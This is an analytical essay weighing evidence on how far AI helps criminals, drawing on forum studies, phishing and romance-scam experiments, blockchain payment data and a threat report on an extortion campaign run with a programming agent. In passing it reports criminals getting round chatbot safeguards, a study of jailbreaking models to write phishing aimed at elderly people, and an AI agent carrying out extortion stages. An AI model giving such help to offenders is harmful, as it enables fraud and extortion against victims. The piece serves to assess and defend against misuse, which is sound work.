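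AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in crime. Hughes and colleagues use the term "criti-hype" for warnings that make a technology seem more powerful, which can attract investment and encourage rules that only large firms can afford to follow. A company facing lawsuits over misuse, however, has reason to play down what its model contributed. Amazon's incentive was simpler. It had a legal duty to report, and it told Bloomberg that it over-reported to avoid missing anything. Police forces and child protection bodies need money and public attention, and a growing AI threat can help them get both. They may also prefer an early warning that proves exaggerated to a late one.

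Sceptics can overstate their case too, and debunking a famous number wins them attention. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont, who wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", because investigators keep finding stolen passwords and unpatched devices behind attacks. Those findings are good evidence that AI has not revolutionised how attackers get in, but they don't show whether attackers used AI to obtain the passwords or write their tools. The forum research by Hughes and colleagues found little disruption from AI, but it leaves out serious organised crime groups and states, so it cannot rule out larger gains among them.

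Outsiders cannot ignore company figures, because companies hold evidence that public records lack. Socure traced one fraud ring through 38,241 transactions at 465 organisations within 90 days. That averages 82 transactions per organisation, less than one a day, which a single bank might easily overlook. Complaint statistics would include the ring only where a victim noticed a loss and reported it. AI companies can see which model an offender used and what he asked it, though usually not whether the crime succeeded.

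But Socure's public-sector customer base more than doubled in 2025, and a network that covers more organisations will record more attacks even if offenders make no more of them. That growth could not produce an 8,000% increase by itself. To make the claim testable, Socure would need to publish the number of AI attacks in each year on the customers it had in both years, and the rule it used to label attacks as AI.

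## How do offenders take up AI, and what limits their gain?

The AI attacks that Socure counts are only part of a crime. Criminologists describe an offence as a crime script, a sequence of stages from preparation to getting the money out. The script for an online fraud might start with obtaining tools and stolen data, continue with forging an identity and deceiving victims, and end with laundering the victims' money. AI can make one stage much faster without increasing what the offender earns.

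Few offenders carry out the whole script themselves. In the 1980s, as Hughes and colleagues recount, small numbers of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools to break into computer systems. Later hackers sold tools to customers who found them hard to use, which created a second trade in helping those customers. Sellers then found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together, which led to cybercrime-as-a-service. Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, describe the result as an industry that gives its tedious maintenance work to poorly paid contractors.

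A beginner who wants a fake login page for a bank can rent a kit that provides one. Suppose the kit costs $50 a month, including hosting and technical support. A chatbot that builds an equally good page for free saves him $50 a month, but he has to repair the page himself when it breaks. However impressive the chatbot's work, it saves him at most the price and trouble of renting the kit.

An offender who already writes his own software saves time instead. If programming takes up a share s of a group's work and AI makes it k times as fast, the group's output is multiplied by:

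1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

The gain from speeding up one task is limited by the share of total time that task takes, a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a criminal group spends 5% of its time on programming and AI doubles the speed of that work, the group gets about 3% more done, and even instant programming would add only 5%. For a group that spends 40% of its time on programming, the same two improvements would add 25% and 67%. Hughes and colleagues think most cybercrime businesses are closer to the first case, because their success depends more on administration and organisation than on code.

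### Learning from other criminals

Offenders also have to find out that a tool is worth using. Social learning theory, long established in criminology, holds that people take up crime by associating with others who commit it, approve of it and expect to gain from it. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, consider this theory better suited to street crime and drug use, where methods change slowly, than to cybercrime. They add the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. In this theory, a person hears of a new tool, forms an opinion of it with peers, decides whether to adopt it, uses it, and then keeps, adapts or abandons it. People adopt a tool faster when it has a clear advantage, suits what they already do, is easy to understand and try, and visibly works for others.

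Offenders can easily try a chatbot, but it is harder for them to tell whether it helps them commit crimes, because successful criminals rarely publish their results and the person recommending a tool may be trying to scam the buyer.

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) compare cybercrime to a start-up company and describe six stages of growth. A new type of crime needs preconditions, such as a payment system that strangers can use. Newcomers have to overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill, and then find a way to expand. Bottlenecks slow their growth, as do defenders who respond well. Finally, the crime reaches saturation, when too many offenders compete for the same victims or resources. Most warnings about AI and novices concern the barriers to entry, but a crime that is easier to start may still fail to grow.

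Criminal start-ups also lack investors. The *Silicon den* team wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that cybercriminals run technology companies with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall", since they must pay for new products out of their own profits. This makes it hard for them to develop their own AI. The security company ReliaQuest says the criminal market focuses on selling access to existing AI because purpose-built tools are expensive and unreliable. Lack of capital matters much less to someone who only wants to use an ordinary chatbot.

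### A bottleneck in laundering

Suppose a fraud group can reach 1,000 people a week and convince 20 of them to pay, but its launderers can handle only 10 payments a week. The group can complete only 10 frauds a week, because each one requires both a convinced victim and a laundered payment.

| | People reached | Victims convinced | Payments laundered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
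| AI doubles reach | 2,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Laundering doubles, reach does not | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Both double | 2,000 | 40 | 20 |

Doubling the group's reach adds nothing to its completed frauds until laundering expands.

Real groups can benefit from a surplus of victims. If the launderers can handle only a fixed number of payments, whatever their size, the group can choose the largest. Suppose a quarter of the victims can pay $5,000 and the rest $500. With 20 victims, the group launders five large payments and five small ones, worth $27,500. With 40, all ten payments can be large, worth $50,000, so doubling the group's reach raises its takings by 82%. The group could also use AI to reach the original 1,000 people with fewer staff and save on wages.

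The victims' losses may not rise and fall with the criminals' gains either. Someone whose payment gets stuck in a frozen account may not recover the money. In the second row of the table, the number of people who pay doubles, but the group's usable income does not change.

The 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target shows that this kind of bottleneck predates chatbots. The attackers probably intercepted 40 million card numbers in under three weeks. Alex Holden, a cybercrime consultant quoted in CIO's *Target hackers have more data than they can sell*, thought nobody would buy cards in such quantities even at $1 each. Two months after the breach, Krebs on Security (2014) reported that banks were cancelling the unsold cards and the thieves were selling huge volumes at reduced prices. The thieves would have gained little by stealing twice as many numbers.

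A bottleneck may not be permanent. If fraudsters have more money to launder, they can offer higher fees, and more people may take up laundering. AI might also speed up laundering, and the group in the table would then be limited by the number of people it could convince.

### What forum members do with AI

Cybercriminals discuss their tools, methods and disappointments on forums, and the widest study of what they write about AI is by Hughes and colleagues. They searched CrimeBB, their archive of more than 15 years of forum posts, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it), and found 808,526 threads. Of these, 97,895 began between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025.

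The researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 across topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI coding. About four in five of the model's picks were relevant, but it was almost always wrong about what each thread contained, including the 106 it labelled as cases of someone using AI to overcome a barrier, which would have counted as uplift. The researchers discarded the labels and relied on their own reading.

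Researchers studying hacking forums found no significant evidence that beginners had used criminal chatbots successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. Members with no programming experience could get code from a chatbot but couldn't tell which part had failed or how to ask for a fix. Beginners also wanted company, and a chatbot could give them the same information but not the friendships and shared identity that forum members valued as part of learning to hack. These findings describe what beginners did on forums, and trials that give beginners AI and test them directly can produce different results.

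Experienced programmers used AI for ordinary coding tasks in place of web searches and reference sheets, and many of the success stories came from their legitimate jobs or hobbies. Checking the code used up some of the time they saved. The researchers found no credible account, up to the end of 2025, of a forum member using a language model to discover a new software vulnerability. They treat members' praise for AI with caution because people are bad at estimating their own productivity.

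### The market for criminal chatbots

Developers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime and free of safety restrictions, on most major forums until late 2024. These products attracted press coverage and many requests for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found little discussion of anyone using them profitably. One product's developers, apparently tired of the publicity, wrote that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results without it.

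Dupont and colleagues found a similar market. They studied 163 threads from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors, posted between January and July 2025. Fifty threads mentioned 27 criminal AI products, 21 of which came up only once or twice. Some products vanished within months for lack of buyers. Forum members called several products scams, or mainstream chatbots under another name, and worried that sellers might have added features to steal from customers.

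The most common theme in the 163 threads was the misuse of legal products, with ChatGPT mentioned most often, but members assumed that AI companies monitored conversations and cooperated with the police. In CrimeBB, members complained from late 2024 that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough effort and delay to discourage large-scale use but do not stop determined offenders.

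However, people would not put so much effort into getting access to something useless. CrimeBB records an active trade in resold chatbot accounts, and some members looked for cheap premium accounts because they kept reaching their usage limits. Sophos' *AI in the underground* also describes sellers of AI access who quickly attracted interest, although their customers often needed help with basic setup. Purchases are better evidence than praise that people find these tools useful. We still can't tell from this trade how many buyers use the accounts for crime, and many of the offers are fraudulent.

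### Spam, bots and romance scams

AI had its clearest effects on schemes that were already automated and earned very little per attempt. In search spam, operators fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising revenue from visitors. Hughes and colleagues found that operators used language models to produce far more text, but people still edited it so that search engines would not downgrade the sites. From 2024 the same operators complained of falling income, because people were asking chatbots instead of searching, or reading the AI summaries at the top of Google's results.

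If a spammer uses AI to double his pages while the income from each page halves, he earns what he did before. AI still gives him uplift in the sense used here, because without it he would now earn half as much. But AI also helped cause the fall in income per page. A spammer with AI can therefore earn more than a rival without it, while both earn less than they would if nobody had it.

Operators of fake social media accounts can also use language models to vary what each account posts, since platforms detect bots partly by looking for repetition. The researchers regard this as an important gain, but one that takes considerable human effort and depends on skills the operators already had. Other members used ChatGPT to make e-books, which they sold. Small schemes like this often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

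Romance scammers used AI to talk to more victims at once, to produce more convincing pictures and voices for a smaller number of victims, and to set up fake accounts. They disagreed about how well it worked. One seller of sexual content wrote that voice cloning helped people trust him, while another forum member warned that victims could expose an automated chat by asking a complicated question. Several thought the market was becoming less favorable to automation, because lonely people were going directly to chatbots and those who remained had become more suspicious. Some advised charging extra for contact with a real person. Forum posts cannot show whether AI messages persuade more victims, but experiments with scam messages test this directly.

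AI may help offenders most with harassment. By 2023 members were selling fake nude pictures of real women for about a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues consider such abuse a more urgent concern than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. Someone who wants to humiliate a person does not need a money launderer or a paying victim, so the bottlenecks that limit fraud do not protect the target.

### A change in 2026

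The researchers later extended their collection to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, members began adopting Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for programming on a large scale, as legitimate software companies were doing. The number of matching threads rose from 97,895 to 175,290, so the monthly rate over the additional seven months was about four times the earlier rate. Changes in what the archive collected could account for part of the increase.

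Many members adopted AI, but it did not bring widespread profits. They mostly used Claude for the general programming that any online business needs, and beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. In a common type of thread, someone announced a finished piece of AI-assisted software and then complained that he couldn't make money from it. For these members, the obstacle was now finding customers rather than programming. Those who sold software services reported falling prices, as one would expect when many people can suddenly produce the same thing. Members also discussed AI agents, largely for routine administration and running bots.

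AI may increase the number of offenders by putting programmers out of work. Forum members increasingly worried about losing legitimate programming jobs to AI, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud and cybercrime. A comparison of tools would not detect this effect, because these developers would add to the number of offenders even if they never used AI.

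The study compares its findings with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese animated series, one person could buy a package of AI agents that does the work of a whole criminal gang. Users of these packages would compete for the same hacked computers, payment channels and customers, which would limit how many could operate. In "vibercrime", offenders use AI assistants for separate tasks while criminal businesses remain organised much as before. Skilled programmers maintain more projects at once, and beginners put many fragile products on the market that they don't understand. The researchers saw modest signs of the first future in the use of agents and bots, and of the second in everyday coding help.

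### Where fraudsters talk about AI

Sundriyal and colleagues used a crime script to study where AI fits in a fraud economy. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, written between February 2018 and January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a darknet discussion forum. They assigned each community to one of the script's six stages and searched for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

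| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Mentions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 104 |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 9 |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 17 |
| False identities | 16,645 | 30 | 18 |
| Attacks on banks (execution) | 6,467 | 3 | 5 |
| Laundering (extraction) | 11,231 | 5 | 4 |

Only 8 of the 1,102 mentions of AI came from communities in the last two stages. Their small size doesn't explain so low a count, because they produced 4.7% of all posts and comments and would have had about 52 mentions if members everywhere had mentioned AI equally often.

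The low count is also partly a result of the comparison. The hacking community produced 62% of all mentions, which is unsurprising for people interested in software. Excluding that community lowers the expected number from 52 to 24, and using the rate found in communities that trade stolen card data lowers it to 17. Eight is still low, but a single busy thread could have made up much of the difference between 8 and 17.

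The researchers describe all three later stages, including false identities, as having negligible AI activity. But members discussing false identities mentioned AI slightly more often than those discussing fraud techniques, and nearly twice as often as those discussing stolen cards. AI can produce images, so forgery is an obvious use for it. The data therefore fit a divide between communities focused on making things and those focused on moving money better than a divide between early and late stages.

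The researchers also counted each post by the community it appeared in, regardless of the stage of fraud it described. A post in the general fraud community about using ChatGPT on victims would be counted under techniques, even though it described execution. The only community representing execution was about banks, so the low count there is little evidence of how much AI is used in romance or investment scams.

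Posts about laundering drew the most discussion, with a median of four comments compared with two or three for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the difficulty of the work and the consequences of mistakes, but they cannot tell from their data which ones apply. If difficulty is the reason, laundering is a plausible bottleneck, and useful AI would help offenders a great deal at that stage. The researchers expect that if offenders ever make substantial use of AI in the later stages of fraud, they will do so first in laundering.

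### What forum silence can show

The University of Edinburgh's announcement, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, describes the CrimeBB research as a study of 100 million posts. The archive is that large, but the main findings about how people used AI come from a close reading of about 3,200 threads. The headline is also more accurate for the period up to the end of 2025 than for the period after it, when adoption became widespread.

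Other sources also indicate that forum members were slow to take an interest in AI. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet* counted fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year on one prominent Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. The low count is more credible because Sophos sells security products and has no commercial reason to play down criminals' interest in AI.

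But a small number of posts doesn't show that few people use AI, since people rarely write about tools they rely on routinely, such as email. Falling discussion is also hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues interpret the decline in talk about dark AI as a sign of disappointment, but think talk about automated article writing may have declined because the methods had matured and people no longer needed advice. Their reading of individual threads supports both judgements, but they could not have distinguished the two explanations from post counts alone.

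The researchers' main argument from silence is that if AI gave forum members a large advantage, someone would sell guides, adapted models or technical support, as happened with earlier innovations. This is a good argument about products that buyers can't get elsewhere, but it is weaker for mainstream AI, because nobody needs a criminal supplier for something that a legitimate company sells. In CrimeBB, for example, when members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no criminal market developed.

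People with the most valuable methods also have reason to keep quiet, since publicity would attract competitors and the police. On Dread, 8.8% of users wrote 48.4% of the material, so the evidence reflects the most talkative members far more than typical users. Dupont and colleagues add that some contributors are security analysts posing as criminals to keep their access to the forums.

The most capable groups do not need a public forum either. Lusthaus (2025) says many cybercriminals work in organised groups that resemble firms, such as DarkSide and REvil, which carried out the ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya in 2021. Members of such a group can exchange advice privately, and state hackers have even less reason to discuss their work with strangers. In CrimeBB, most discussion of deepfake fraud against companies was commentary on news stories. Either few people were committing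 this fraud or those who were did not use these forums.

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. Dupont and colleagues also studied some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting, and found more signs of professional use there. In March 2025, members of one such forum, Exploit, asked for a section on AI, which one member called an integral part of their work. The administrators created it. In May, someone on Exploit advertised an automated telephone caller for bank and cryptocurrency fraud. The advertisement does not prove that the product worked, but Hughes and colleagues had found no comparable market on the open forums for automating the running of criminal services.

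When forum studies find no discussion of large gains from AI, they provide much stronger evidence about amateurs than about organised crime, because closed groups are less likely to discuss their gains where researchers can see. Suppose large gains would produce visible discussion 90% of the time among ordinary forum members, but only 20% of the time in closed groups. Finding no such discussion would then reduce the odds that ordinary members have gained a lot by 90%, and the odds for closed groups by only 20%. These probabilities are invented, but the evidence about amateurs would be much stronger on any plausible values.

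They are also stronger evidence about 2025 than about late 2026. The 163 threads end in July 2025 and the Dread data in January 2026, before most of 2026's advances in AI agents. Only the second CrimeBB sample extends further, and a language model selected 548 of its 575 threads. Hughes and colleagues found in the first sample that threads chosen this way were misleading when read alone, because they over-represented programming conversations and missed more common uses of AI.

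## Does AI make scams more convincing, or only cheaper?

Romance scammers on the forums disagreed about whether AI persuades victims better than a person does. They may profit either way, because AI can raise the success rate or lower the cost of each attempt. Most experiments with scam messages measure only the success rate. Lower costs can do just as much harm, since they change whom a scammer can afford to pursue.

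### Who is worth scamming

An attempt pays for itself only if the money at stake, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost. The smallest loss worth pursuing is therefore:

break-even loss = cost per attempt / success rate per attempt

Suppose a group spends $20 in staff time on each target, and 2% of targets pay. It loses money on anyone who would pay less than $1,000. It could reach 1,000 people who would each lose $5,000 and 10,000 who would each lose $500, so it pursues only the first 1,000. AI could change this in two ways:

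| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Break-even loss | People pursued | Victims | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $20 | 2% | $1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | $100,000 |
| AI makes attempts cheaper | $2 | 2% | $100 | 11,000 | 220 | $200,000 |
| AI makes attempts more convincing | $20 | 3% | $667 | 1,000 | 30 | $150,000 |

In the second row, AI is no more persuasive than the group's staff, but losses double and there are eleven times as many victims. An experiment comparing AI's success rate with the staff's would show no uplift.

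AI can add to losses even if it is less convincing than a person. Suppose an AI attempt costs $2 but succeeds only 1.5% of the time. The group would keep its staff on the richer targets, where a person makes $80 profit per attempt and AI would make $73, and use AI on the other 10,000 targets. Total losses would rise to $175,000.

The example assumes that the group can launder every payment and that nobody was already scamming the poorer targets. Those targets probably receive plenty of generic scam messages, so the change may be from a bad message to a better one.

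### The 54% figure

The best-known experiment on AI phishing is from late 2024, in Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. (Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient.) The researchers tested emails on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing. They randomly divided the participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link.

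| Type of email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Existing spam message, edited to pass filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) wrote that AI-automated phishing emails achieved 54% click rates, compared with 12% for "standard attempts", and called this a 4.5-fold increase. Both percentages are correct, and the report cites the experiment they came from. But Microsoft left out that emails written by human experts also reached 54%. The 4.5-fold difference is between targeted emails and recycled spam, whether a person or an AI wrote the targeted ones.

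The error grew as others repeated the figure. PC Gamer's headline was "People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones", although the most successful human-written email in the experiment did as well as AI. *SoK* (2025), an academic survey, cites industry reports for a 54% click rate in AI-enabled phishing "operations", compared with 12% for traditional campaigns. A Microsoft marketing document lists the 54% under the heading "Speed", although click rates don't measure speed.

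Even the finding that AI matched the experts is weak, because the groups were small. The percentages fit 13 of 24 people clicking in the experts' group and 14 of 26 in AI's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from AI doing 28 percentage points worse to 27 points better. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while AI tailored a separate email to each recipient, so the experiment cannot show how AI compares with experts who tailor every message.

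*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the journal version, gives the same four click rates. A citation dated 2026 may therefore refer to emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in 2024.

### Where the 50-fold profit comes from

Microsoft also repeated the researchers' estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. That number comes from an economic model, not from scammers' actual earnings. In one version, a successful fraud earns $136, a click leads to payment 2.35% of the time, and the scammer's time is worth $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage. An expert's email brings in $1.73 on average and AI's brings in $1.72. AI's email is more profitable only because it costs about 14 cents, while the expert's costs about $2.75, nearly all of it for half an hour's work.

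But the model assumes half an hour of expert work per recipient, although the experts wrote a single email for the whole group. Divided among 24 recipients, that half hour comes to 75 seconds each, and the cost per recipient falls to about 12 cents, slightly less than AI's. AI has the advantage only when a scammer has many targets who are too different to be sent the same message. Heiding and colleagues warn that the experts' email would probably do badly with a larger, more varied group.

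In the model, each copy of the recycled spam also takes 15 minutes, so ordinary phishing is unprofitable under every assumption tested. This result is hard to believe, because the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body cited in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), recorded just over a million phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025.

### Larger tests and older recipients

Two field tests inside organisations had far more participants. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested internal phishing, which appears to come from a colleague, on about 9,000 employees of one organisation. AI-written messages did as well as human-written ones.

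The second test compared personalised emails with generic ones. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues used an automated system to collect public information about 7,700 people and write emails based on it. The recipients worked at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). The security company Phishing Tackle reports that the personalised emails had nearly three times the click rate of the generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

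A person could have tailored those emails too. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per person to research and write emails by hand for four people. At the Russian wage, each of those emails would cost about $3.10, roughly a hundred times as much as the automated email. Doing this for 7,700 people would take more than 4,300 hours.

When tailoring costs this little, cheaper scams also become more convincing to many recipients. Phishing Tackle notes that scammers used to reserve targeted messages mostly for people such as finance directors and system administrators. If a scammer would have researched a finance director by hand anyway, the director may now get an email no more persuasive than before. But a junior employee who would have received a generic message now gets a tailored one and is nearly three times as likely to click. In the attributable-share formula, the success ratio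 for clicks would be about 1 for the director and nearly 3 for the junior employee.

Older people are a frequent target of fraud. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California, with no comparison group. Twelve volunteers (11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 18%) clicked a link. Heiding and Lermen call them "compromised", although they had only clicked a link.

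The 11% does not measure uplift, because there were no human-written emails for comparison. The recipients and messages also differed from those in the 2024 experiment, so the similar figure for recycled spam there, 12%, does not show that AI's emails are as weak as spam. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

### A week of conversation

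A romance scam depends on weeks of conversation rather than a single email. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) had 22 volunteers text two partners for seven days, without telling them that one was an AI. Both partners tried to build trust, following an agenda based on scammers' methods but limited to friendship. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers and the human partners 18%. Volunteers also gave the AI higher trust ratings, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007).

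The result for the app is less certain. The percentages correspond to about ten people agreeing to the AI's request and four to the human's. The same volunteers dealt with both partners, so a suitable test uses only those who agreed to one request and refused the other. With these counts, an exact test gives a p-value below the usual 5% threshold only if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The requests also differed, with the human recommending a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app.

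The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular duties. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and some praised it as a good listener. The AI may have been better at conversation, or it may have given them more attention, which a criminal group could also provide by hiring more staff. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment could not test whether AI is good at getting strangers to reply.

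The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But insiders said that cost was still an obstacle to having AI run the conversations, because trafficked workers were cheaper. The experiment suggests that AI might nevertheless be more convincing than a newly trained worker.

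That may change as AI prices fall. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, the work that AI did in the experiment. Senior staff took over to get the money, a stage that insiders considered too important to automate.

### Cloned voices and faces

Scammers can use a cloned voice or a swapped face to pass a check that would otherwise end the scam. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders described scammers using synthetic faces or voices, for example in short video calls to reassure a victim. If half of all victims ask for a call and leave when they don't get one, a convincing fake would double the number who stay. But some operators used real people as stand-ins for these calls, and replacing a stand-in with a fake might save only wages.

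An impostor using their own voice is unlikely to sound like a particular victim's grandson, so cloning gives the scammer a new ability. But it should still be compared with what impostors could do before, which was to use an unfamiliar voice, blame a bad line and tell an urgent story. Tests in which people try to pick out cloned recordings do not provide that comparison. Even if listeners mistook every clone for the real person, cloning would add few victims if most of the people it fooled would have believed an impostor without it. A clone that listeners often identify as fake in a quiet laboratory may also still fool a frightened grandparent.

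In a more useful experiment, researchers would phone two groups of consenting volunteers with the same harmless request, using a clone of a relative's voice for one group and a stranger's voice for the other. The difference in how many complied would be the uplift from cloning, at least for that request.

### Do scams that buy AI earn more?

Scam operations with links to AI vendors received $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for those without, according to data from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The ratio is about 4.5, the same as in Microsoft's phishing comparison, but only by coincidence.

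According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis used data on known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. Larger operations can afford more tools of every kind, and that alone could produce the ratio between buyers' and non-buyers' takings. Suppose AI has no effect on takings, and 100 large operations earn $5 million each while 900 small ones earn $400,000 each. If half of the large operations but only 5% of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers will average about $2.8 million and the others about $650,000, a ratio of 4.3.

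But a group whose workers use free ChatGPT accounts, or pay for accounts by card, would count as having no link to AI. If there are many such groups, the comparison will understate AI's effect.

The number of payments suggests greater volume more than greater persuasiveness. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* gives 35.1 transfers a day for AI-linked operations and 3.89 for the rest, a ninefold difference. If the operations in both groups lasted equally long, those linked to AI took about half as much per transfer. That could be because AI made it worthwhile to pursue people with less money, or because large operations already handled many small payments before they bought any AI. The Next Web concludes that AI-linked operations reach more people and convert more of them, but payment records cannot establish the second part because they do not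 show how many people were contacted.

The average loss per crypto scam rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, so recent crypto fraud cannot be explained only by scammers making cheaper attempts on poorer victims. Scammers may have become more persuasive or chosen richer targets, or the mix of scams may have changed.

Chainalysis could test whether AI increases takings by following the same operations over time. If it does, an operation's revenue should rise after its first purchase from an AI vendor, compared with operations of similar size and growth that bought later. Revenue should also fall among a vendor's customers if the vendor suddenly closes. Chainalysis could also repeat its comparison with purchases unrelated to AI, such as web hosting. If scammers who pay for hosting also earn 4.5 times as much as those who do not, the original ratio probably reflects the size of the operation.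 To separate persuasion from volume, Chainalysis would then need to know how many people each operation contacted and how many of them paid.

### Between a click and a payment

Nobody lost money in any of these experiments. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a payment, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%. At AI's click rate in their experiment, 1,000 emails would lead to between 3 and 43 payments. If clicks led to payment equally often after every kind of email, this uncertainty wouldn't affect AI's relative advantage. But someone who clicks because they're curious about a message on their own work may still stop when asked for their bank details.

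*Engineered Persuasion* did not measure clicks either. Participants, who knew the phishing was simulated, said how convincing they found messages with four levels of workplace detail and what they would do with them. Such a survey can help compare messages, but the paper does not present the answers as an estimate of real clicks.

Experimenters also make sure their emails arrive, whereas real scammers have to get past filters. Heiding and colleagues edited the recycled spam until every email program they tested accepted it. AI can help scammers evade filters by varying each message, but it can also help filters detect phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%, far too high for an ordinary inbox.

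Banks can stop a fraud even after the victim is fully persuaded. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on one of Heiding and Lermen's emails told them he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. If banks blocked half of all fraudulent payments, losses would fall by half, but AI's relative advantage would not change. If banks looked for accounts that suddenly receive many payments, they would mainly catch the high-volume fraud that AI makes cheaper.

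People may also become harder to fool. In the 2024 experiment, about 40% of those who commented on AI's emails said that the personal details had made them trust the message. Such details reassure people partly because they assume a scammer wouldn't bother to find them. That assumption will weaken as tailored scams become common. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of Czybik's team work, already recommends including personalised attacks in staff training. Heiding and colleagues note that the large profits in their model may last only until people and companies adapt.

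After Gressel and colleagues told their 22 volunteers that one partner had been an AI, 20 correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this mostly to hindsight, because nearly all the volunteers who became suspicious during the week had decided that their partner was human. Still, there were evidently clues, and people who expect to meet AI online may notice them sooner. The AI ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer, more capable models may leave fewer clues.

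## What did AI contribute in documented attacks?

Companies and police have investigated many attacks that, unlike the scam experiments, had real victims. None of these attacks had a control group, so anyone judging what AI added has to reason from the details of each case.

One method is to list the stages of the attack, mark those where the offender used AI, and ask what he would normally have used instead. The last step is to ask whether AI changed the attack's speed, its scale, the skill it required, or its outcome (what the offender obtained). An extortionist who uses AI to write his ransom note in a minute rather than an hour works faster, but if the victim was never going to pay, the outcome is the same.

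### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The first two columns of the table below follow Anthropic's account. The other two are inferences, because Anthropic had nothing to compare the campaign with.

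| Stage | What Claude did | Likely substitute | Probable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems | Free scanning software, or access bought from another criminal | Speed |
| Breaking in | Gave live help and collected passwords | An experienced accomplice | Speed, perhaps skill |
| Avoiding detection | Disguised malicious programs | Rented malware or a hired programmer | Speed and cost |
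| Sorting stolen data | Picked out financial and personal records | Several people reading files | Speed and scale |
| Extortion | Suggested ransom amounts and wrote tailored notes | Old ransom notes | Unknown |

Claude helped at every stage, though the criminal may not have needed it for all of them. Sorting the data is the best candidate for real uplift, because one person could hardly read the files of 17 organisations in a month. Without AI, the criminal would have had to recruit a gang to do it.

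The attacker was probably not a beginner, because he gave Claude a file of his preferred methods. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, also said that the gain was for skilled attackers, who can now do alone what might have taken a team. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had stayed closely involved in directing this campaign, which fits better with the attacker having supplied his own methods.

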